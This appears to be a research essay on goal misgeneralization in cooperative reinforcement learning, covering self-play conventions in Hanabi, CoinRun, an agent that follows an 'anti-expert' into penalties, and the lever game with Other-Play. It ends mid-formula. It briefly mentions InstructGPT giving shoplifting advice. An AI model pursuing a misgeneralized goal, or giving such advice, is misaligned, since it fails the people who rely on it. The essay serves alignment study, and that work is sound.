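# Partner-specific conventions as an instance of goal misgeneralization

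## Self-play, conventions and goal misgeneralization: the background

An artificial agent can learn a cooperative game by playing it repeatedly with a copy of itself. Teams trained this way often become very strong, but their members can be nearly useless to any other partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found this in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited supply of hints. Their agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same training method. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner read the hint as an instruction to play the second.

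Both agents could play Hanabi, as their scores with their own partners show, but they interpreted the hints differently. This looks a little like goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It could also simply be a loss of competence, or the predictable result of training agents on the wrong objective. The answer depends a good deal on how these terms are defined, so the definitions come first.

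### Cooperative games and self-play

The usual formal model of a cooperative game with hidden information is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, and sets of possible actions and observations for each agent. At every step, each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action based on its observations and actions so far. The joint action moves the game to its next state, perhaps with some randomness, and yields a reward that all the agents share, so no agent can gain at another's expense. The game ends after a fixed number of steps.

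A policy, written π, is the rule that takes an agent from its history to its next action. For two players with policies π₁ and π₂, the value of the pair is the total reward they can expect:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R_t\right]$$

Self-play is training in which an agent's partners are copies of itself or agents learning jointly with it. It searches for the pair of policies that makes J as large as possible. Now suppose that two separate training runs produce two such pairs, π⁽¹⁾ and π⁽²⁾. Cross-play takes one member from each and measures

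$$J(\pi^{(1)}_1,\pi^{(2)}_2)$$

*Cross-play* usually refers to pairing agents from independently trained runs of the same algorithm, as in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). A cross-play score far below the self-play score means that the two runs settled on incompatible ways of playing. Hu and colleagues also varied the size and layout of the neural network from run to run, so their paired agents differed in somewhat more than the random seed. They treat cross-play as an easier substitute for testing zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on a strategy beforehand. An agent that cannot work with partners trained in nearly the same way is unlikely to work with agents trained by another method, let alone with people.

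The two scores can differ even in very simple games. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that must swerve left or right to avoid running into each other. Two robots that train together will settle on a side, and either side works equally well. If training is as likely to end on one side as on the other, robots from separate runs match half the time and crash the other half, even though none of them is a bad driver. With a reward of 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0.5.

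Self-play earned its reputation in chess, Go and poker, where this problem does not arise. Treutlein and colleagues note that all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, so it does not matter which one training finds. In a cooperative game, however, two policies can each be optimal with their own partner and still fail when paired with each other.

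### What counts as a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969, using game theory. He started from coordination problems, in which people can combine their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. For example, two friends want to meet for dinner and do not mind which of two restaurants they go to. A convention is an arbitrary solution to such a problem that persists because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others conform.

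The full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, is more demanding. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in some recurrent situation, is a convention if and only if the following conditions hold and it is common knowledge that they hold:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
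- everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, on condition that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer general conformity to some rival regularity R′, on condition that at least all but one conformed to R′, where nobody could follow both R and R′ at once.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. Eating is not a convention, even though everybody does it, because there is no alternative that would work as well.

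A private code in Hanabi easily passes some of these tests. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left. The agents share a reward, so their preferences coincide. Each does best by following the code as long as the other does, and "red" could have carried the same message.

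Expectation and common knowledge are harder to find in a neural network trained only by reward. But philosophers have doubted that conventions require that much self-understanding even among people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. In his view, they still speak it by convention, because its arbitrariness depends on their situation and how the practice arose, whatever they think about it. An agent that has never encountered an alternative to its own code would be in much the same position.

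Lewis's definition also concerns groups, whereas an agent in self-play coordinates with itself. Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that one person cannot have a convention with himself, because coordination problems come from ignorance of what others will do and nobody is ignorant of his own past behaviour in that way. *Convention for One* (2026) disputes this with the case of Kate, who takes a pill at night if she is awake, cannot remember afterwards whether she has done so, and starts tipping the bottle over as a sign to herself. She could have given the upright bottle that meaning instead. Self-play in a game like Hanabi is an easier case than Kate's, because the two copies hold and see different cards, so each lacks information the other has. For trained agents, then, it seems reasonable to keep the core of Lewis's account and drop its demands on what the participants know. A convention in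 this sense is a regularity that solves a coordination problem and could just as well have been different.

### CoinRun and the two definitions

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization involves a single agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for each attempt. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach.

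The agent still moved through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had required exactly the same behaviour, and the agent had learned the second. A level with the coin somewhere in the middle is a distinguishing situation, one in which the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour, and training had included no such situations.

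Several descriptions of the rival goal may fit the agent's behaviour. The agent might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which favours "move right". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how promising a position is, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two components of one agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, even in this simple game.

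To define this kind of failure, Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. On one explanation the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R. On the other it is a device, meaning a fixed policy d that optimizes nothing. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were in advance (the weights η):

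$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The likelihood for a device is just the chance that the policy d would produce τ. For an agent, a popular choice makes a trajectory exponentially more likely the more reward it collects under R. A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there,

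$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In words, the system does badly by the intended measure, and assuming that it pursues a goal explains its behaviour better than assuming that it follows a fixed routine. The same framework gives each candidate goal R a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid world, with one candidate goal for every accessible square. They took a policy that had learned to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and compared ways it might carry over to new layouts. For each, they calculated the negative log probability of the policy's path under the agent and device explanations, where a lower figure means a more probable path. When the policy kept walking to the goal's old location, the figures were 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation, so the path was much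 more probable under the agent explanation. When the policy had only memorized one route and got stuck after the starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69, which narrowly favours the device explanation. When the policy reached the goal wherever it was, they were 10.5 and 30.5. The agent explanation is favoured in both the first and last cases, but the policy in the first case can be identified by its low reward.

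The formula is hard to use outside toy examples, because someone has to choose sensible weights over possible goals and the sums soon become intractable. Langosco and colleagues also concede that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the framework. This is important for conventions because two players produce the trajectory together, so a muddled result may come from an aimless agent or from a purposeful one whose partner keeps undoing its work.

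*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a looser definition that applies to any learning system. A system is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning might mean changing the prompt or training the system a little more. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the task that goal sets well, without tuning. The system need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

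For their own examples Shah and colleagues set three requirements:

- the system behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, without further training there;
- it visibly keeps clear skills in the new setting;
- an observer can attribute a goal to it, in that there is some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the best possible.

The third condition needs the word "non-trivial" because an agent stuck in a corner would otherwise meet it by being perfect at staying there. The CoinRun agent meets all three conditions because it misses the coin, still clears the obstacles, and is very good at getting to the right-hand end.

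This definition differs from the earlier one in requiring that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If an agent heads purposefully for the wrong place but could not have reached the right one, Langosco and colleagues would still count it as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. In CoinRun the difference is slight, since an agent that can cross a whole level can presumably stop at a coin halfway, and putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels greatly reduces the error. In a cooperative game, what an agent can achieve is much less clear, because it also depends on the partner.

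### Underspecification and misspecification

CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin and not for running right, but on the training levels that reward fitted both goals equally well. Researchers call this underspecification, a term also used more widely in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data of the kind they trained on. Their simplest comparison is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to choose one over another. If the training process responds only to the score, it returns an arbitrary one of the equally good models, and which one may depend on something as incidental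 as the random seed. The choice doesn't affect the score, but it can matter a lot once the model meets new conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong solution. In one such case, a program that diagnosed skin lesions learned to rely on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink carried information that the rest of the image might not, so the best-scoring model on those data had to use it. Any two models trained on such data should share this fault, whereas models from an underspecified process should differ from one another under stress. When D'Amour and colleagues tested models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, they found such differences in every application.

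By this measure, self-play conventions look like a very pure case of underspecification, since agents from different runs score the same with their own partners but do badly when paired with each other. CoinRun is less typical. Langosco and colleagues say that underspecification is present there too, but their agents made the same mistake across several random seeds. The reward did not determine which goal the agents learned, and the learning method's biases led to the same one each time. So an underspecified goal need not produce varied behaviour, although it does among self-play agents.

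Reward misspecification differs from goal misgeneralization in that the training reward itself favors something other than what the designers want. More data scored the same way would only reinforce the error. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how a badly behaving system scores on the reward it trained on. It scores well if the reward was misspecified and badly if the system misgeneralized its goal.

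This works less well when it is unclear what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps the model had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong and the model learned what it was taught. Shah and colleagues do not say which explanation is correct. Self-play raises a similar doubt, because its reward correctly measures how well the team did, but its objective does not cover partners from outside the team.

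Four questions need answers for each failure with a new partner. The first is whether the training feedback was correct. This depends on what the designers wanted the agent for as well as what the score measured, since a sound measure of teamwork with a copy may be a poor measure of teamwork with a stranger. The second is which skills survive the change of partner. A low joint score does not settle this, as the robots that crash half the time can still steer. The third is what goal fits the behaviour. The agent should do nearly as well as possible on that goal in the new situation, and the goal should be substantial enough that a broken agent would not satisfy it by accident. The fourth is which partners or situations were missing from training. CoinRun's training levels never had the coin anywhere but at the end, and an agent that has only played with itself has never met any other partner.

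## An agent that follows its guide into penalties

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralization, an agent learned to follow a guide around a simulated world and kept following when the guide was wrong. The guide was a scripted program, not a copy of the agent, so this isn't self-play, but the outcome is similar in that the agent does well with the kind of partner it trained with and very badly with another. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the agent, describes its behaviour as "objective misgeneralisation" and cites Shah and colleagues for the idea.

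### How the agent learned to follow

The world contains bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres, and each episode has its own hidden order for visiting the spheres. The first sphere a player enters always earns 1 point. After that, the player earns 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. After a mistake, the player continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The order repeats as a cycle, and following it in reverse earns the same points. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

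The agent can find the order by trial and error or by watching an expert bot that knows it. The agent earns points only for the spheres it visits itself, not for staying near the bot. But it is also trained to predict where the bot is relative to itself, which makes the network keep track of the bot. The bot disappears and reappears at random during an episode, so the agent has to remember the route and continue alone. The agent is called MEDAL-ADR, after its memory, the expert, dropout (the disappearances), the attention loss (the prediction task) and automatic domain randomization.

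Automatic domain randomization is a way of making the training tasks harder as the agent improves. Bhoopchand and colleagues tied it to a measure of how much the agent gains from the expert. If E is the expert's score, and A is the agent's score with the expert present throughout (full), for the first half only (half) or not at all (solo), the measure is

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

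An agent that only follows the expert has a cultural transmission (CT) score of about 0.75, because it matches the expert while the expert is there and earns nothing afterwards. An agent that follows and then remembers scores close to 1, and one that ignores the expert scores about 0, however good it is at the task. During training, the range of tasks widened when CT was high and narrowed when it was low, which kept CT between roughly 0.75 and 0.85.

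This adjustment also kept agents dependent on a guide. In a simpler experiment without it, with four spheres in a small empty world, the agent first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by itself, after which CT fell back towards 0. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the same study, reports that agents no longer reached this last stage when the worlds grew as the agents improved.

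### The anti-expert and the flipped view

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with three bots: the usual expert, a bot that behaved randomly, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The bots no longer disappeared. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds, in worlds with five spheres and randomly generated obstacles. The worlds measured 32 by 32 metres, which according to the preprint is larger than any the agent trained in. All three pairings used this size, so it does not explain the difference in results between them.

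The agent typically visits the spheres correctly on its first try when it follows the expert. But it also follows the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next, accumulating penalties for as long as the episode lasts. It then does far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually finish with 0 or 1 point.

The agent's observations also include its past rewards, so it has information that something is wrong. It could easily reduce the penalties by picking one of the other four spheres at random after a mistake. Two of the four count as correct at that point, because either direction around the cycle earns reward. A random choice would therefore be right half the time, while the anti-expert is always wrong.

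In another test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner unchanged but flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They call this a failure to generalize, but not goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer shows the skills it had. Their three requirements separate the two cases fairly well. The agent behaves badly in both, but with the anti-expert it still crosses difficult terrain and copies another player's route, and it does very well at a substantial task, imitating the demonstration. With the flipped view, it does nothing well except stay where it is, which is too trivial to count.

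The flipped view illustrates this failure but doesn't test it systematically, so it provides little evidence of how often agents break in this way. It does show that the incompetent agent is the less harmful of the two, because a stuck agent stops collecting penalties.

The distinction affects which improvements would help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using separate models of its environment and of what is rewarding. A better model of the environment should reduce incompetence, but it may also make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward model is biased. MEDAL-ADR does not plan with explicit models like these, but greater competence would probably have a similar effect. If it were faster over rough ground, it could keep up with a faster anti-expert and reach more wrong spheres.

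### Was the feedback correct, and could the agent have done better?

The training reward was sound, since it was positive for the right spheres and negative for the wrong ones. The agent still scores poorly on that same reward at test time. By Langosco and colleagues' criterion, this points to a misgeneralized goal rather than a misspecified reward.

Shah and colleagues take the intended goal to be visiting the rewarding spheres, but Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, and they adjusted the training tasks to preserve that trait. In one of their tests, the expert demonstrated one of two equally good directions around the cycle, and over 1,000 trials every cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction. They correctly report this as evidence of faithful imitation, but the same faithfulness leads to the penalties when the demonstration is bad. The case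 for calling this misspecification seems weak, because no one on either team wanted an agent that imitates whatever the consequences. Still, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a misspecified goal and a misgeneralized one can occur together, and one could argue that the choice of tasks contributed here even though the reward was right.

Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which is harder to show. MEDAL-ADR can certainly move between spheres, but it is less clear that it can discover their order without help. In a run that Bhoopchand and colleagues plot with no bot in the world, the agent fails to solve the task. Another agent, which they trained without any expert, did not learn to experiment either and avoided the spheres. Shah and colleagues say that it should be straightforward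 in principle for the agent to realize from its rewards that it is visiting the wrong places, but it would not learn from this where to go instead.

Their definition allows for some quick tuning, and a little more training might be enough for the agent to find the order itself. The agent in the small empty world learned to do this, but only after it had learned to follow. That setting was much easier, however, and Shah and colleagues do not report trying such tuning. The failure when an anti-expert is present from the start could therefore be partly one of capability.

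An experiment in the preprint avoids most of this difficulty. The bot showed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent switched with it. In other tests, when the bot disappeared after a correct demonstration, the agent could repeat the route and keep scoring well for several more stretches of 900 steps. So it very likely still had the right order in memory and could have kept earning points by ignoring the bot. The preprint plots only one episode, which is weak evidence of how regularly this happens. But it is a cleaner example of goal misgeneralization than the better-known anti-expert test, because the agent had what it needed to achieve the intended goal.

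### Which goal fits the behaviour

DeepMind's summary, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, gives the agent's goal as "follow the red agent", where the red agent is the bot. The longer paper describes the goal as imitating a demonstration. An experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues distinguishes these slightly different goals. A bot demonstrated an incorrect route for the first half of an episode and then disappeared, and the agent continued along that route. An agent whose goal was to stay close to the bot would have had nothing left to pursue, so imitation is the better description. When the bot is still there and changes its route, the current demonstration seems to override the remembered one.

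Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the bot disappears. As with the wall in CoinRun, several substitutes for the intended goal fit the evidence.

Copying might also be a habit rather than a goal. The difference does not matter under Shah and colleagues' definition, which depends only on whether the behaviour amounts to doing some task well. It would matter for Langosco and colleagues, who compare a goal-directed explanation with one in which the agent follows a fixed policy. The agent can keep up across new terrain and with bots of different speeds, which favours the goal-directed explanation because a memorized sequence of movements would fail there. A general rule such as "do as the other player does" is harder to exclude, and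 the answer would depend on how plausible one considered it beforehand.

### Whether following a guide is a convention

Following the expert bot is not a convention, because it solves no coordination problem. The agent and the bot do not need to match each other, since each earns its own reward and the bot keeps to its script whether or not anyone follows. The choice between the two directions around the cycle is somewhat arbitrary, but the agent could go the opposite way from the bot and earn just as much.

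The habit of following was not arbitrary either. When a guide is always right, following it is a good way to find the order, and avoiding the spheres it visits would do badly. Two players could have a convention that the guide marks the spheres to avoid, and this would work as well as the usual arrangement. But the bot's behaviour was fixed in advance, so only following could succeed in training. The agent learned a fact about its partners, that they could be trusted, which later stopped being true.

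The failure resembles a partner-specific convention because training never included a partner for whom the agent's habit was wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues say the failure is unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "do what the guide does" therefore called for the same behaviour whenever the guide was visible. Similarly, an agent in self-play never meets a partner who reads its private code differently.

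Training did vary how fast the bots moved and how often they disappeared, and the agent coped well with this variation. The preprint also tested it with random noise in the bot's movements, which training had not included. The agent could work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and could still succeed by following with 50%. But a slow or unsteady expert is still heading for the right sphere, so following it remains correct. None of these variations was a distinguishing situation, so although the agent generalized across a fairly wide range of partners, it still had no experience of the one difference that separated the two goals.

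### Training with less reliable guides

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with varied experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect such an agent to learn when to trust a guide and when to explore for itself. Shah and colleagues mention the same remedy, citing the preprint.

A rough calculation suggests why including anti-experts in training could work. Suppose a share q of training episodes contained an anti-expert, and count each sphere as worth 1 point with an expert and −1 with an anti-expert. An agent that follows every guide then averages 1 − 2q per sphere. An agent that follows experts but stops soon after the first penalties averages close to 1 − q. In the original training q was 0, and the two scored the same. With any larger q the second agent would earn more, so training would favor it, though only weakly if q were very small.

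The calculation also suggests that varied guides might remove the wrong goal but leave an agent that abandons a bad guide and then does nothing. The agent that trained without an expert learned this kind of caution. Stopping is better than following an anti-expert, but it is not the intended behaviour. For that, the agent would have to learn to find the order alone, and a curriculum that kept CT high would hinder this, since CT falls as solo performance improves.

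Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest the remedy but do not report trying it. The preprint mentions experiments on how an expert's reliability affects the learning of cultural transmission, but the published paper still leaves selective trust to future training. Shah and colleagues tested the general idea on CoinRun. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to reach it anywhere in the level. This is encouraging, but the agent can see a coin wherever it is placed, whereas an agent following a guide has to infer the guide's reliability from what happens afterward.

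Shah and colleagues also warn that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before a system is in use. Guides can be wrong in many ways, and an agent trained with anti-experts that err from the first sphere might still follow a guide that is right for 900 steps and then starts making mistakes.

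## The lever game: what self-play leaves open and what it gets wrong

The agent that followed an anti-expert had never encountered an unreliable guide in training, so the natural remedy was to vary its partners. Whether that helps depends on which partners we add. The lever game, which Hu and colleagues use to explain their training method Other-Play, is small enough that we can work out the effect exactly.

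Two strangers each pick one of ten levers, once, without communicating. If they pick different levers, they get no reward. If they pick the same lever, they get a shared reward of 1, except for one lever, which gives 0.9. Both know the rewards, but the levers have no names or positions that both players could refer to, so neither can reason that the other will take "the first one".

### What each choice earns

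Suppose first that all ten levers pay 1. Strangers can then do no better than pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average. Lowering the reward on one lever to 0.9 lets two strangers who reason alike earn 0.9, because both can single out that lever.

Self-play does not use this. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1.0. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so the pair earns 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, averaged over 30 random seeds, self-play agents reached 1.0 in training and then failed with partners from other runs. Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

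The exact numbers matter little. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same puzzle with four colours, three of which are worth 12 while red is worth 10. Strangers earn 4 on average if they choose at random among the three, but 10 if they both choose red.

It matters more that the players meet only once. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in a repeated game, both players could start by choosing randomly among the three best colours. If they match, they repeat that colour. If they don't, each either keeps its own colour or copies the other's, with equal probability. They soon agree, and their long-run average approaches 12 without either choosing red. Repeated lever games also appear in later work, including *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), where each player sees the levers numbered differently.

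### Two faults in the self-play score

Suppose an agent picks the 0.9 lever with probability s and the others with probabilities p₁ to p₉. With a copy of itself it earns, on average,

$$J_{\mathrm{SP}}=0.9\,s^2+\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_i^2$$

The agent reaches the highest possible value, 1, by always pulling any one of the nine better levers. All nine score the same, so the choice among them is underspecified. As is usual with underspecification, agents from different runs make different choices.

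Self-play does not reject the 0.9 lever by chance. Always pulling it scores 0.9, which is less than always pulling any of the other nine levers. Self-play therefore ranks the best choice for strangers below nine worse ones, and longer training or a better optimizer would only make agents reject it more reliably. Hu and colleagues observe that always pulling the 0.9 lever is the only policy that methods of this kind would never choose. Agents from different runs all share this fault, much as any program trained on the marked skin lesions would have learned to rely on the ink.

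Most of the loss comes from ranking the nine levers above the one that pays 0.9. Without common labels, two strangers choosing among the nine can earn at most 0.11 on average, however they choose. They can earn 0.9 only if they stop preferring those levers.

The reward is accurate in every training episode, so the problem is which partners training averages it over. Whether that counts as misspecification again depends on what the designers wanted. We can't learn much about competence from this game, because pulling a lever takes no skill that an agent could keep or lose.

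### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues change the average. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards as they were. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, which makes 362,880 of them. Exchanging the 0.9 lever with another is not a symmetry, because it changes what a match pays. If Φ is the set of symmetries, Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest value of

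$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the copy acts under a random relabelling φ of the levers. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the copy pulls lever 3 in only one ninth of the relabellings. But if the policy is "pull the 0.9 lever", the copy always pulls it too, because no symmetry of the game moves that lever.

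More generally, reshuffling spreads the copy's choices evenly over the nine levers, so that it picks each with probability (1 − s)/9 whatever its favourites were. The score becomes

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}=0.9\,s^2+\frac{(1-s)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 when the agent never pulls the 0.9 lever and 0.9 when it always does. It no longer depends on the individual probabilities p₁ to p₉, so favouring one of the nine gains nothing, and the safe lever now ranks first. In practice, each agent receives its own random relabelling of the game at the start of every episode, and training is otherwise unchanged. Hu and colleagues compare this to domain randomization, in which an object detector learns to ignore the camera angle because the angle keeps changing.

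Hu and colleagues also argue that if two designers each choose a learning rule, the best possible meta-equilibrium is for both to choose Other-Play. A learning rule is a procedure that takes in a game and produces a policy. A pair of rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer could do better by switching rules while the other keeps theirs. Without labels, a rule that can produce "pull lever 3" is just as likely to produce "pull lever 7", so any rule in effect offers an even mixture of relabelled policies. Other-Play picks the mixture with the highest return.

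It is not the only one. If the other designer uses self-play, the partner never pulls the 0.9 lever, and pulling it earns nothing, while any other lever earns 0.11. Two designers who both use self-play therefore have no reason to change separately. Against a partner with no known favourite among the nine, the safe lever is the better choice only if the partner picks it with probability t such that

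$$0.9\,t>\frac{1-t}{9}$$

which requires t to be above about 0.11. An agent that chooses entirely at random picks it with probability 0.1, which is slightly too rarely. This narrow miss turns out to defeat several other ways of training.

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the game's symmetries. In the lever game they are obvious from the payoffs, but Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a game's symmetries is in general as hard as finding a network's, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Requiring exact symmetry may also be too strict. If the three better colours in Tewolde and colleagues' example paid 11.9, 12 and 12.1, no two would be interchangeable, so Other-Play would reduce to self-play and choose the 12.1. That works if both players know the payoffs exactly, but Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Eric van Damme that even slight uncertainty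 about the payoffs may be reason enough for both to choose red.

Sometimes no option stands out. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five equivalent ones. Other-Play stops the agents from forming a fixed habit such as "always pick green", but gives them no way to agree on a card. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see where the other is attending during seven rounds of pointing before the final choice, so the pair can settle on a card during the game.

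### Why adding strangers does not help

A more obvious way to prepare an agent for strangers is to include some in its training. Suppose that a share q of its partners are fixed agents from other self-play runs, and the rest are copies of itself. The strangers' favourites are spread evenly over the nine 1.0 levers. The following arithmetic is not Hu and colleagues' own, but it is short. An agent that commits to one of the nine levers matches every copy and one stranger in nine, so it earns

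$$(1-q)+\frac{q}{9}$$

An agent that always pulls the safe lever matches its copies and no strangers, so it earns

$$0.9\,(1-q)$$

The difference is 0.1(1 − q) + q/9, which is positive for every q from 0 to 1.

| Share of strangers (q) | Committing to one 1.0 lever | Always the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 |

Adding strangers lowers both scores but never reverses their order, and the advantage of the 1.0 lever grows slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. Treutlein and colleagues similarly conclude that when all the partners are self-play agents, the best response is to choose at random among the 1.0 levers.

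If the strangers are replaced with relabelled copies of the agent, as in Other-Play, committing to a 1.0 lever still earns (1 − q) + q/9. The safe lever now earns 0.9 whatever q is, because a relabelled copy of an agent that pulls it pulls it too. The safe lever therefore earns more once q exceeds 0.1125. Relabelled copies disagree about the nine levers as much as strangers do, but they help because they change along with the agent. If the agent finds a policy that works with strangers, its copies use that policy too, whereas a fixed stranger keeps its old habit and the agent earns less with it by switching to the better policy.

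Before they arrived at Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents each on Hanabi, pairing agents only within their own population. The agents averaged about 23.5 points with their own population and about 20 with the other. The two populations used colour hints in different and arbitrary ways, and Hu and colleagues attribute the good scores to how seldom the agents gave such hints. The populations also differed less in their settings than the agents in the main experiments, so the scores are not directly comparable with those results. Hu and colleagues count this among their failed attempts and say the failure is unsurprising in hindsight, because the approach would necessarily fail in the lever game.

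The calculation above does not quite cover these populations, because their members learned together rather than staying fixed. But such a population is a larger self-play team, and in the lever game its four agents could agree on one of the 1.0 levers and earn the full reward.

Hu and colleagues also tried training a series of agents, in which the first acts at random and each new one learns to play well with its predecessors. This fails in the lever game. With a random partner, a 1.0 lever earns 0.1 on average and the safe lever earns 0.09, so the second agent picks one of the nine 1.0 levers. Later agents do best by matching that choice, so none learns to pick the safe lever.

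A newer method has the same weakness here, although it needs no list of symmetries and does very well in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) give agents a large bonus for keeping their choices random during training, then have them take the action they favour most. They prove that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries.

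In one of their test games, two actions give each player 2 if the players match and −2 if they pick different ones of the two, while a third guarantees both players 1. Against a random partner, the third action earns 1 and the others average 1/3, so the method finds it. In the lever game, the safe lever is the least attractive of the ten against a nearly random partner, so by the same reasoning the method would never select it. Forkel and colleagues report a comparable failure in a game where one player can sacrifice reward to show the other a hidden animal. When the sacrifice is large, the first player gives up instead, because its partner's guesses are too random to justify it.

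### Label-free coordination and the ties that remain

Hu and colleagues described the setting informally, as one in which designers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. Treutlein and colleagues turned this into a precise problem, label-free coordination. Each designer receives the same game under a random relabelling, runs the agreed algorithm σ on it, and keeps one agent from the resulting team. The agents then play the original game together. With two designers, the problem is to find

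$$\max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi^{(1)}_1,\pi^{(2)}_2)\right],\qquad \pi^{(i)}\sim f_i^{*}\,\sigma(D_i)$$

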